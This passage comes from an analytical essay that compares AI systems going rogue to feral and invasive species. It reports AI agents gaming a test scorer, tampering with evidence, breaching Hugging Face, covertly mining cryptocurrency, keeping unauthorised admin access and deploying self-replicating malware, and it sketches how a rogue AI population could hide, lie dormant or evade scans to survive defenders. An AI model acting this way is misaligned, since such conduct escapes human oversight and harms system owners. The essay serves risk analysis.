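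Feral animals can still depend on people. Street pigeons nest on buildings and eat food that people drop, and they would be much scarcer without cities. Gering and colleagues count a population as feral once people stop trying to support its reproduction, even if it lives on farmland or in a city. By a similar standard, an AI model could be feral in a data centre staffed by technicians, as long as nobody was running it on purpose.

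Such a model would still need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts this to seven chips, which fit in one standard eight-chip server. At a rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, that server costs $480 a day. Electricity is a small part of this, since the server draws about ten kilowatts, or $24 a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

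Hardware also breaks. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At that rate, an eight-chip server would have an interruption about once every nine months. If a model rented its server, the hosting company's staff would replace broken parts without knowing who the customer was. If people stopped making chips and 9% of existing chips failed each year, half would be gone in a little over seven years, though the power grid would probably fail much sooner.

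A self-supporting model could cover its server bill more easily if models became cheaper to run. If the cost of running a model of a given ability halved every year, the $480 server bill would fall to $15 in five years. But the model's customers could run an equally cheap model themselves. Suppose a translation sells for $100 because a human translator charges that much. Once anyone can get the same translation from a model for $5, a self-supporting copy can't charge much more than that. The income of a model that earned money honestly might therefore fall along with its costs, unless it could do something its competitors couldn't.

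A feral AI could avoid paying rent by stealing computing power. Boudry expects that it might take some processing time unnoticed, but would have to keep fighting off the security industry to hold on to it. Small models would have an advantage because more computers can run them. A model with 20 billion parameters at half a byte each takes up ten gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer, and there are far more of those than eight-chip servers. This doesn't establish whether a model that small could find new machines and defend its place on them.

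Open weights remove another form of dependence, because a copy can run elsewhere without anyone stealing or leaking the parameters. People also routinely retrain open models to remove their refusals. A model's good behaviour may therefore be more like seed retention in rice than the cob of maize, because fairly small changes can undo it. Retraining doesn't make the model better at supporting itself, though.

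### Does competition breed selfish AI?

An AI model that could survive without its makers might have no tendency to do so. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would create that tendency. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences in how well individuals survive and reproduce. He argues that AI development meets all three conditions because companies build varied systems, copy what works and drop the rest.

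He expects the winners to be selfish, pursuing their own interests with little regard for people. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Careful developers can't prevent this by building altruistic systems, because less altruistic systems will outcompete theirs.

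Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets the three conditions, but it has mostly produced obedient animals because people kill aggressive dogs or don't breed from them. They accept that blind natural selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks uses a definition broad enough to include breeding but draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection. AI systems are still domesticated because people control their reproduction. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

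*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic rather than dominant. But a sycophantic system isn't necessarily easy to control. A model that has learned to please its graders may hide its mistakes, since graders prefer good news.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could select AI systems for lethality, just as some people breed vicious dogs. The company in Hendrycks's example is a breeder too. It selects for profit without checking how the agent makes it, so it gets an agent that breaks the law.

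Suppose a company runs 100 sales agents, ten of which mislead customers. Misleading agents earn $120 a day and honest ones earn $100, and the company regularly replaces all its agents with new copies in proportion to their earnings. After 13 rounds, more than half of the agents mislead customers, although nobody wanted this. If the company instead finds and deletes a quarter of the misleading agents each round, they eventually disappear. Deleting one in six would keep their share constant. So Hendrycks is right about companies that seldom check for misleading agents, while Boudry and Friederich are right about companies that check often enough and object to what they find.

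### When control is incomplete

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. Even very simple digital systems have evolved cheating and parasitism under ecosystem conditions.

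They also warn that controlled breeding can turn into uncontrolled evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection most strongly favors whatever helps an organism escape it.

Farmers have bred other organisms by accident for centuries. People weeding by hand pull out the plants that look least like the crop, so some weeds have come to resemble it. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* cites barnyard grass that mimics rice and a weed called false flax. Some farmers in Vietnam respond to African swine fever by removing only the visibly sick pigs. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* (2026) warns that this may favour strains that cause milder or slower disease, because pigs infected with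 them stay in the herd and keep spreading the virus.

Engineers face the same problem when they give bacteria a "kill switch", a gene meant to kill them outside the laboratory. If containment depends on one gene, a population large enough to treat a field will almost certainly produce mutants that escape it, according to *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*. For example, if one cell in a million loses the switch, a billion cells will include about a thousand without it.

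The same could happen with copies of an AI system. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies are running and 1% of them have a quirk that helps them evade a security scan. The scan removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. After each scan, the survivors multiply until there are 1,000 again.

| Scan | Evasive share before the scan | Copies left after the scan | Share of copies removed |
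|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 15 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 34% | 175 | 83% |
| 3 | 96% | 481 | 52% |

By the third scan, the defenders' method has nearly stopped working, but only if the copies differ in ways that they pass on. If all 1,000 were identical, the survivors would be no better at evading the next scan. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without useful variation. AI agents might vary more, because they can rewrite their own instructions, build up different memories or receive further training. Defenders can also change the scan, whereas a kill switch in a released bacterium stays the same.

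Animals control very strictly how their own cells reproduce, but even so, that control sometimes fails. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another and have evolved as separate lineages. Most cancers also escape the body's control, but they die with the body because they can't live anywhere else. Escaping control is therefore not enough to ensure survival afterwards, and very few cancers do both.

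### The exchange in PNAS

In July, PNAS published Boudry's reply, *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of his earlier essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and supports banning them, but he disputes that current research is close to producing them.

One example in the PNAS paper is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and keeps the promising versions. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that decide which versions produce new ones, so this is still breeding. The paper also argues that open-weight models have many users with different aims, which makes their development more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims produced most breeds and crops. A criminal who trains a model to commit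 fraud is also breeding it for a purpose.

This is a fair description of what happens now, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because thousands of independent breeders can't agree to stop and only one of them has to release something that copies itself. Boudry himself thinks it's plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody wants them to. He expects an arms race between those systems and defenders that neither side wins permanently.

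In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that society should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, without waiting for certainty. They add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to detect. Deception could give a system leverage over people, which might help it gain the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Some systems have already copied themselves in tests, though Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this did not result from evolution.

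If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. Once customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, as opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops has done. He also notes that breeders always judged animals by outward traits, since they knew nothing about genes. He argues that a language model has nothing to gain from deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

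That may be true of a single conversation after release. During training, however, developers reinforce the answers that graders approve of, and they release the models that pass their tests. If misleading graders earns approval, the habit is more likely to persist in the released model, and the model doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. Boudry is right that developers retrain models to remove deception when they find it, but this leaves any deception they don't detect.

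### Intelligence, docility and yield

Müller and colleagues argue that the comparison between AI and farm animals fails because people select for different traits in each. Breeders wanted more milk or larger seeds, which did not make a cow or a maize plant harder to control. AI companies want intelligence, and people control other species largely by being more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to switch off.

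Chess programs consider only chess moves, however. A company that wants an agent to run a project for a week needs it to plan, use tools, write software and get round obstacles. The same skills could help the agent find a server, pay for it and avoid the people trying to shut it down. Selection for useful intelligence therefore makes an AI system more able to survive without people, even if it has no inclination to. This is the main difference from breeding maize for a bigger harvest, which made the plant less able to survive on its own because keeping its seeds on the cob helps the farmer but makes it bad at spreading.

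Breeders have also selected for docility directly, which the contrast between milk and intelligence leaves out. Tameness is one of the main differences between dogs and wolves, and working dogs such as border collies are both quick to learn and obedient, so breeders can select for both traits together. AI companies also try to produce both, by training models to solve hard problems and follow instructions.

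It is hard to check that the docility is real. A wolf cub can't work out that its breeder will kill it for biting and then behave well until nobody is watching, but an advanced AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they argue that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that gradual selection for hidden selfishness would need many generations in which developers never noticed and corrected it. This is a good objection to the evolutionary story but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a deceptive system that arises in another way, such as through the reasons for seeking power discussed earlier.

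Harm may not require intelligence, either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. An intelligent, docile system might also stay fairly docile after it escaped. One reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still behave more like dogs than wolves, because they inherit the traits breeders gave their ancestors. Gering and colleagues similarly conclude that going feral doesn't simply reverse domestication.

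### Measuring how close a system is

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also published in PNAS in July, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose checking each AI system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself or other agents.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
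- These can change, for example through rewriting or further training.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or a cloud account.

An ordinary coding agent with a long-term memory may already have most of these. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system that revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. Rainey describes today's large language models as systems that persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce independently. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agent can keep its changes from one day to the next without producing a second agent.

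Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They would also forbid systems from obtaining cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to test in advance that they can shut a system down. Most of these proposals restrict what a system may do, and the letter sets no numerical limits on variation or inheritance. Crawley and Tanaka's condition for growth could supply one such limit, because a population of agents can shrink even if it has all five properties.

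## How far have self-copying programs and AI agents spread?

Computer worms are programs that spread through a network by themselves, leaving a working copy on each computer they infect. Outbreaks have occurred since the 1980s, and researchers have measured some of them almost minute by minute. Worms can't plan or learn, but like guppies, they can spread successfully without much intelligence.

### Three worms

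Code Red, a worm that used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The number of infected computers doubled every 37 minutes, according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at the end of that day and attack the White House website. The worm kept going on a few infected machines that had the wrong date, and it broke out again on 1 August.

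The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Restarting a computer removed Slammer, because the worm existed only in working memory. Network operators stopped most of the spread by blocking its traffic.

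Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it exploited. It spread much more slowly than Slammer but reached far more machines. In January 2009 the security firm F-Secure estimated that infections had risen from 2.4 million to 8.9 million in four days, and some later estimates of the peak were as high as 15 million. A group of companies and researchers stopped the worm's operators from sending it instructions, but this didn't clean the infected computers, and hundreds of thousands were still infected a decade later.

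We can only guess what share of its niche Conficker filled. Another security firm estimated at the time that about 30% of Windows computers lacked the patch. If roughly a billion PCs were in use, that would be about 300 million machines, and nine million infections would be 3% of them. Firewalls protected many of the other unpatched machines, so Conficker probably infected a higher share of those it could reach.

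| Worm | Doubling time | Computers infected | Share of vulnerable computers | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | about 359,000 | probably most | few machines left to infect, then a built-in stop date |
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | about 75,000 | over 90% | clogged networks, blocked traffic, restarts and patches |
| Conficker (2008–09) | about 2 days | 9 to 15 million | perhaps 3% | patches, firewalls and clean-up |

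Slammer fits the strong claim about expansion better than any species described so far, since it filled nearly its whole niche in ten minutes. But that niche was tiny. Slammer infected roughly one in 2,300 of the about 170 million computers then connected to the internet, and it lost most of the infected machines within days.

### Why a worm's growth slows

A worm like Code Red or Slammer picks internet addresses at random and tries to infect whatever it finds there. At first nearly every vulnerable computer it finds is still uninfected, so the number of infections grows exponentially. Later, more and more of its attempts reach machines that already have it, and growth slows, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. The usual equation for this is logistic growth:

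dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of infected computers, K is the number of vulnerable ones, and r is the growth rate while infections are still rare. This equation has no lower threshold, unlike the one for a strong Allee effect, so a single copy can start an outbreak.

Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes gives r = 1.12 per hour. In the table, time zero is when 1,000 computers are infected, and K is 360,000.

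| Hours | Infected, logistic curve | Infected if growth never slowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
| 4 | 72,000 | 90,000 |
| 6 | 253,000 | 849,000 |
| 8 | 345,000 | 8 million |
| 10 | 358,000 | 76 million |

The curves are almost the same for the first two hours, so early counts are of very little use in predicting where an outbreak will stop. To make that prediction, researchers need to know K, the number of vulnerable machines.

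Slammer's spread slowed sooner than the logistic equation predicts. If the worm had followed the equation, it would have spread from one computer to 90% of 75,000 machines in under three minutes. It took longer because its traffic clogged the networks it was using to spread.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) warned a few months before Slammer that attackers could rapidly take over vast numbers of computers. Slammer showed that the warning was right about the speed. However, a worm can attack only the flaws its author programmed it to use, so its niche shrinks as owners install patches. An AI system might find new flaws itself, and then K would no longer be fixed.

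### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication here means an AI system setting up another running copy of itself that could do the same. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which broke this into smaller tasks, such as obtaining a model's weights, getting money and computers, and keeping a copy running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, given ten attempts at each task. It could rent cloud servers and write simple programs that spread themselves. Models were worse at passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

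A group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process instead, and reported in March 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems had copied themselves. One of the successful models had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Each system already had its own model files and a suitable computer to run them on, so it didn't have to break into other computers or earn money. The test therefore didn't show whether the systems could spread without that help.

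In the basic test, the researchers told the systems to replicate themselves, so a success was evidence of ability but not of drive. The group also reported cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction. These cases are more relevant to drive, but a prompt can make copying an obvious step without mentioning it. For example, an agent told to keep working whatever happens has a good reason to make a backup if it learns that somebody is about to shut it down.

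Later tests required models to break into the computers they copied themselves to. In a Palisade Research study published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80% of the time in some scenarios, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The success rate had risen sharply in a year. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that the world was "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

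Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. This is a fair criticism of the test as a forecast, though an intruder can choose companies with weaker defenses.

Another group built a prototype virus that uses AI to break into computers, then runs the AI on those computers' graphics chips to find its next targets. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes it as self-sustaining because it can run its AI on the machines it infects. Its creators designed it to spread, so it is evidence of what a person could release rather than of what a model would do by itself.

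### Small models on cheap devices

Large models need expensive chips, whose owners tend to monitor them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a self-replicating model could run on cheap household devices instead. They found that small models could already do many of the separate steps but could not reliably combine them.

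One of those steps is getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device. A nine-billion-parameter model did this on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. An ordinary worm's author would have to prepare it for each type in advance. Capability could therefore widen an AI system's niche, much as technical inventiveness may let a bird eat food that other birds can't reach.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 15 connected Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, ran a model with 26 billion parameters. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of text, often short words) a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. If the model needed to write 100,000 tokens to find more boxes and set up another copy on them, it would take about three days.

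Copying from start to finish worked only with larger models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, spread to all eight devices in a simulated network in four trials out of five. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The connection it used to reach the devices had no password protection, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

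Critics also say that the controlling model ran elsewhere during the experiments, and they don't accept that this was self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The criticism matters because the models that could complete the task were too large to run on the devices. A species in the same position would thrive in captivity but fail to breed in the new habitat.

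The gap may not last. Suppose copying takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A small model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 60%, and at 99% it succeeds in 90%. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon after.

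Such a replicator might double only every few days, but Zhou and Freeman think it would be hard to shut down because no single company would control the devices. If it doubled every three days, it would grow from one copy to a million in two months. Defenders could stop its growth by removing about a fifth of the copies every day. That may be difficult with TV boxes, because their owners rarely update them and might notice only that videos play slowly.

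Very small models are less convincing candidates for spreading this way. Saxton ran a billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home and gave the model a list of three devices it was allowed to switch on. It generated a report that it had switched on a garage light, which was not on the list and did not exist.

An agent might also spread without copying a model. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that text files of about 50 kilobytes define some agents, including those built with a program called OpenClaw. These files hold the agent's instructions and memories, while the model runs on someone else's server. The files are about 130 times the size of Slammer, whereas a nine-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter is about 12 million times Slammer's size. These agents would be easy to copy, but they would depend on access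 to a model, and its provider could close their accounts.

### Breaking into a protected network

The most capable models can now break into networks far better protected than a TV box. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from its hardest simulated company network. The designers of that network, Zero Energy, had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the institute had reported the first model to get through a much easier simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

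In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for hacking. No security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. So the test shows that a well-built network is no longer enough protection by itself, but not how often the same model would get past people trying to stop it.

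Breaking into a network is also only one part of spreading. The institute did not ask the models to copy themselves to the network or keep running there, and an office network might not have the chips to run them. Before GPT-6.2 Astra could copy itself anywhere, it would have to get its own weights out of OpenAI. If a person used it to break into 100 companies, the break-ins would not create any new copies of the model.

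### Resources that nobody asked for

In all these tests, someone gave the model a task that involved breaking in or copying. In a few other cases, agents have taken resources their instructions did not call for.

A case that became widely known in early 2026 involved ROME, a coding agent developed by a team at Alibaba. During training, the company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but traced the traffic to the agent. It had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of its chips to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

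The developers described the mining as a side effect of training the agent by trial and error with access to tools, and did not report that it tried to copy itself or spend any money. Although the mining looks like instrumental convergence because it brings in money, the agent may have been more like the one that hoarded keys than like one with a plan. Mining also usually earns much less than the chips cost to rent, so it would be a poor way to support a copy on rented servers.

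An Anthropic experiment provides a clearer case of agents using replication to pursue their goals. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language. The copies deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble conflicts it had already seen in real use.

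The malware copied itself, not the model. It was useful because the other agents kept getting in the way, a conflict that would not have arisen if they had worked on separate programs. This is evidence that ordinary goals can lead to spreading programs when agents compete, but it doesn't suggest that Claude had a general goal of copying itself.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The Hugging Face breach gives much better evidence about motives, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

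In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data to prove it had done so. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks started a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. More than 50 others joined within hours. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

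The agents quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they started several projects to fool it or tamper with the evidence. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

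The agents behaved like Bostrom's agent that has made its 32 paperclips and keeps using resources to check them. Although their goal was limited and they probably had what they needed to reach it, they took far more because they were unsure whether it would count.

The agents did not seem to be trying to survive. Some deliberately ended their own runs so the others could learn something about the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the agents' other reasons for joining the attack as finding solutions to specific tasks and getting hold of shared infrastructure or passwords. These are means to an end, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts, but the list does not include self-copying.

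OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its technical report, describing the agents' actions as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI has an interest in that interpretation, but outside investigators who read the transcripts agreed with it. However, the investigators looked mostly at one week of activity and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, though they say such systems are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report.

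The agents did try to keep their access. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found tools and notes that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of a system. This didn't require the earlier runs to continue. Similarly, animals can move into a burrow after the animal that dug it is gone.

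The group also grew without any agent copying itself. OpenAI launched every agent, and agents that were already running joined the group through the message board. Activity fell when many of the runs ended on 12 July. To sustain their population, the agents would have had to launch replacements faster than their runs ended.

OpenAI could have stopped the test sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. It then began shutting down the test. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved, which had never left its servers.

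The main model was an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI had also trained the main model while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission. If doing so helped some of them complete their training tasks, training may have rewarded the same behaviour that later caused the breach. So capable models probably would not all have had this drive to the same degree.

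### Has anyone found an AI population in the wild?

As of early December 2026, nobody had documented a self-sustaining population of AI systems outside the control of the people who deployed them. Recent news about self-replicating AI mostly covered the Anthropic study of household devices. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considered even the threat it described less new than it seemed.

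AI companies might be the first to find an established population of AI agents, since their own networks have plenty of suitable chips. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in a May 2026 report that models already had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without the company's permission) inside these companies. That conclusion was about what models could do, and a small group that a company finds and shuts down would not count as established.

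The lack of reports is good evidence against a large population, because rapid growth is hard to hide. If a single copy had escaped on 1 September and doubled every three days, there would have been about a million by the end of October. Somebody would very likely have noticed the network traffic, the electricity use or the missing computing power. Slammer's traffic, for example, disrupted networks within minutes, so its operators could not keep it secret.

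A few copies that were not multiplying could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI took 12 days to recognise what its agents were doing on its own systems, even though hundreds of them were involved and there had been an alert in June. A single copy on a rented server would be much harder to notice. Achiam may be right that some rogue AIs already exist and aren't very good at being rogue, but there is currently no way to count them.

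## Which limits on species would planning and exact copying remove?

Many barriers to introduced species come from the way organisms move and breed. For example, a spongy moth carried to a new forest by car can't check beforehand whether the forest has enough males. An AI agent that could plan ahead and copy itself exactly would avoid some of these problems, but it would face others that moths don't, and it might see no reason to spread.

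### Choosing, waiting and hiding

Foresight makes an attempt to spread more likely to succeed. People seem to have used it to reach Sahul, the Ice Age landmass that joined Australia to New Guinea. Bird, Condie and colleagues (2019) argue in *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* that people crossed the sea to get there on purpose. But even a sea crossing like this doesn't require foresight. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) note in *The cultural niche* that one other land mammal, a rodent, reached Australia. It presumably drifted there.

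An AI agent could also wait for better conditions. Adult spongy moths live for only a week or two, so a colony with too few of them can't wait long for more to arrive. Some seeds can wait for decades by lying dormant. A copy of an AI model saved on a disk costs very little to keep, so a population too small to grow could stop running most of its copies until a new security flaw appeared or computing became cheaper. At least one program would have to keep running to restart the stopped copies.

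Hiding from defenders slows a population's growth. If each copy uses only 5% of a chip's time so that the owner doesn't notice it, it works 20 times more slowly, and a population that would have doubled every three days takes two months to double. Defenders could then stop its growth by removing just over 1% of its copies a day, instead of about a fifth. Hiding therefore helps the population only if it makes copies at least 20 times harder to find.

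An agent with foresight might also stop expanding because it predicts that taking more servers would alarm people. This makes expansion less likely, but it also makes restraint hard to interpret, because an agent that was satisfied with the servers it had would look the same as one waiting for a better chance to take more.

### Identical copies

Exact copying removes some of the problems of small populations. A single copy needs no mate and can't suffer from inbreeding, and later copies are as capable as the first.

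But exact copies all have the same weaknesses. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each year of finding a way to stop a particular model everywhere. A population of only that model has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If the population includes ten unrelated models, each with the same risk and each needing a separate fix, the chance that at least one lasts ten years is about 99%.

Identical copies also can't adapt through natural selection, so the population would have to adapt by learning or by rewriting itself. Copies that rewrite themselves are no longer identical and may end up with different goals. An agent that wanted its goals to last might therefore prefer to keep its copies identical and accept the weaknesses they share.

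Agents can also get variety by recruiting other systems. In their model of AI populations, Crawley and Tanaka count an existing AI system that joins the population as an addition, just like a new copy, and members can run on different underlying models. But recruits might not have the same goals as the agents that recruited them.

### Learning and speed

Copies of an AI agent can share what they learn almost at once. A person takes years to learn to hunt seals and needs a teacher. An AI agent can write down a new way into a network and send the note to every other copy within seconds, much as the agents in the Hugging Face breach did on their message board. Copies can also exchange parameters changed by further training, which involves far more data but no teaching. This sharing makes expansion more likely because a population has to solve each problem only once. But mistakes spread just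 as fast, and defenders could plant a false note that misled every copy. The messages might also reveal where the copies are.

Copying can also be much faster than breeding. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, Richerson and Boyd (2020) put the minimum interval between human births at nearly half that of our ape relatives, and credit culture for the difference. Even so, a human population that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. An AI population that doubled every three days would double nearly 3,000 times as fast.

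One reason introduced plants leave suitable land empty is that they haven't had time to reach it, and speed would mostly remove that limit. It wouldn't increase the number of usable servers, and even the fast-spreading Slammer worm filled only a tiny niche. Speed would help a new population of agents only if they copied themselves faster than people could shut them down.

### Changing the surroundings

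Most invaders can do little to change the place they arrive in, but people can make a place more habitable. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people in Africa burned vegetation widely and stored water roughly 70,000 to 50,000 years ago, and slightly before. An AI population could do something similar by earning money and paying for more servers.

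Suppose an AI population starts with access to 1,000 servers, each server can run one copy, and each copy earns enough to add half a server. The population can then reach 2,000 copies, because 2,000 copies add 1,000 servers to the original 1,000. If each copy adds nine-tenths of a server, the limit is 10,000. If each adds one server or more, this limit disappears, and the population grows until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity.

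This makes expansion more likely, and it could matter more than any other difference because it removes the fixed limit that stopped Slammer. However, a fast-growing population would then depend on slow industries. Companies take months or years to build a data centre and connect it to the power grid, and people would have many chances to refuse.

Whether this would harm people depends partly on whether they and the machines need the same things. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) cites the principle that two species can't stably share one niche, but leaves open whether AI and humans would compete for the same one. The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants, and suggests that machines, which don't need oxygen or food, might leave room for people too. But machines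 and people both need land and energy.

### Goals that breeding did not shape

An AI agent doesn't start with a toad's tendency to multiply, which makes expansion less likely. *PropensityBench* (2025) describes this tendency as widely believed to come from evolution. However, Boudry and his critics in PNAS disagreed, in part, about whether selection among AI systems could produce the same tendency.

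A model might also learn the tendency to expand from the human writing in its training data. And an agent with no wish to expand may work for someone who has one. According to the Scientific American article, the immediate danger will probably come from such combinations. In a company with a human owner and AI-run operations, for example, the owner would supply the drive to expand and the AI much of the ability.

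### How people reached nearly every land habitat

Humans are the strongest evidence that capable agents expand into whatever is open to them. According to Boyd and colleagues, people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and nearly the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago, they lived in almost every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania.

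The archaeologist Curtis Marean recounts in Scientific American's *How Homo sapiens Became the Ultimate Invasive Species* that many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out soon after people arrived. Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to the climate. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two closely related kinds of human, also disappeared after our species moved into their lands, though some of their DNA survives in people today.

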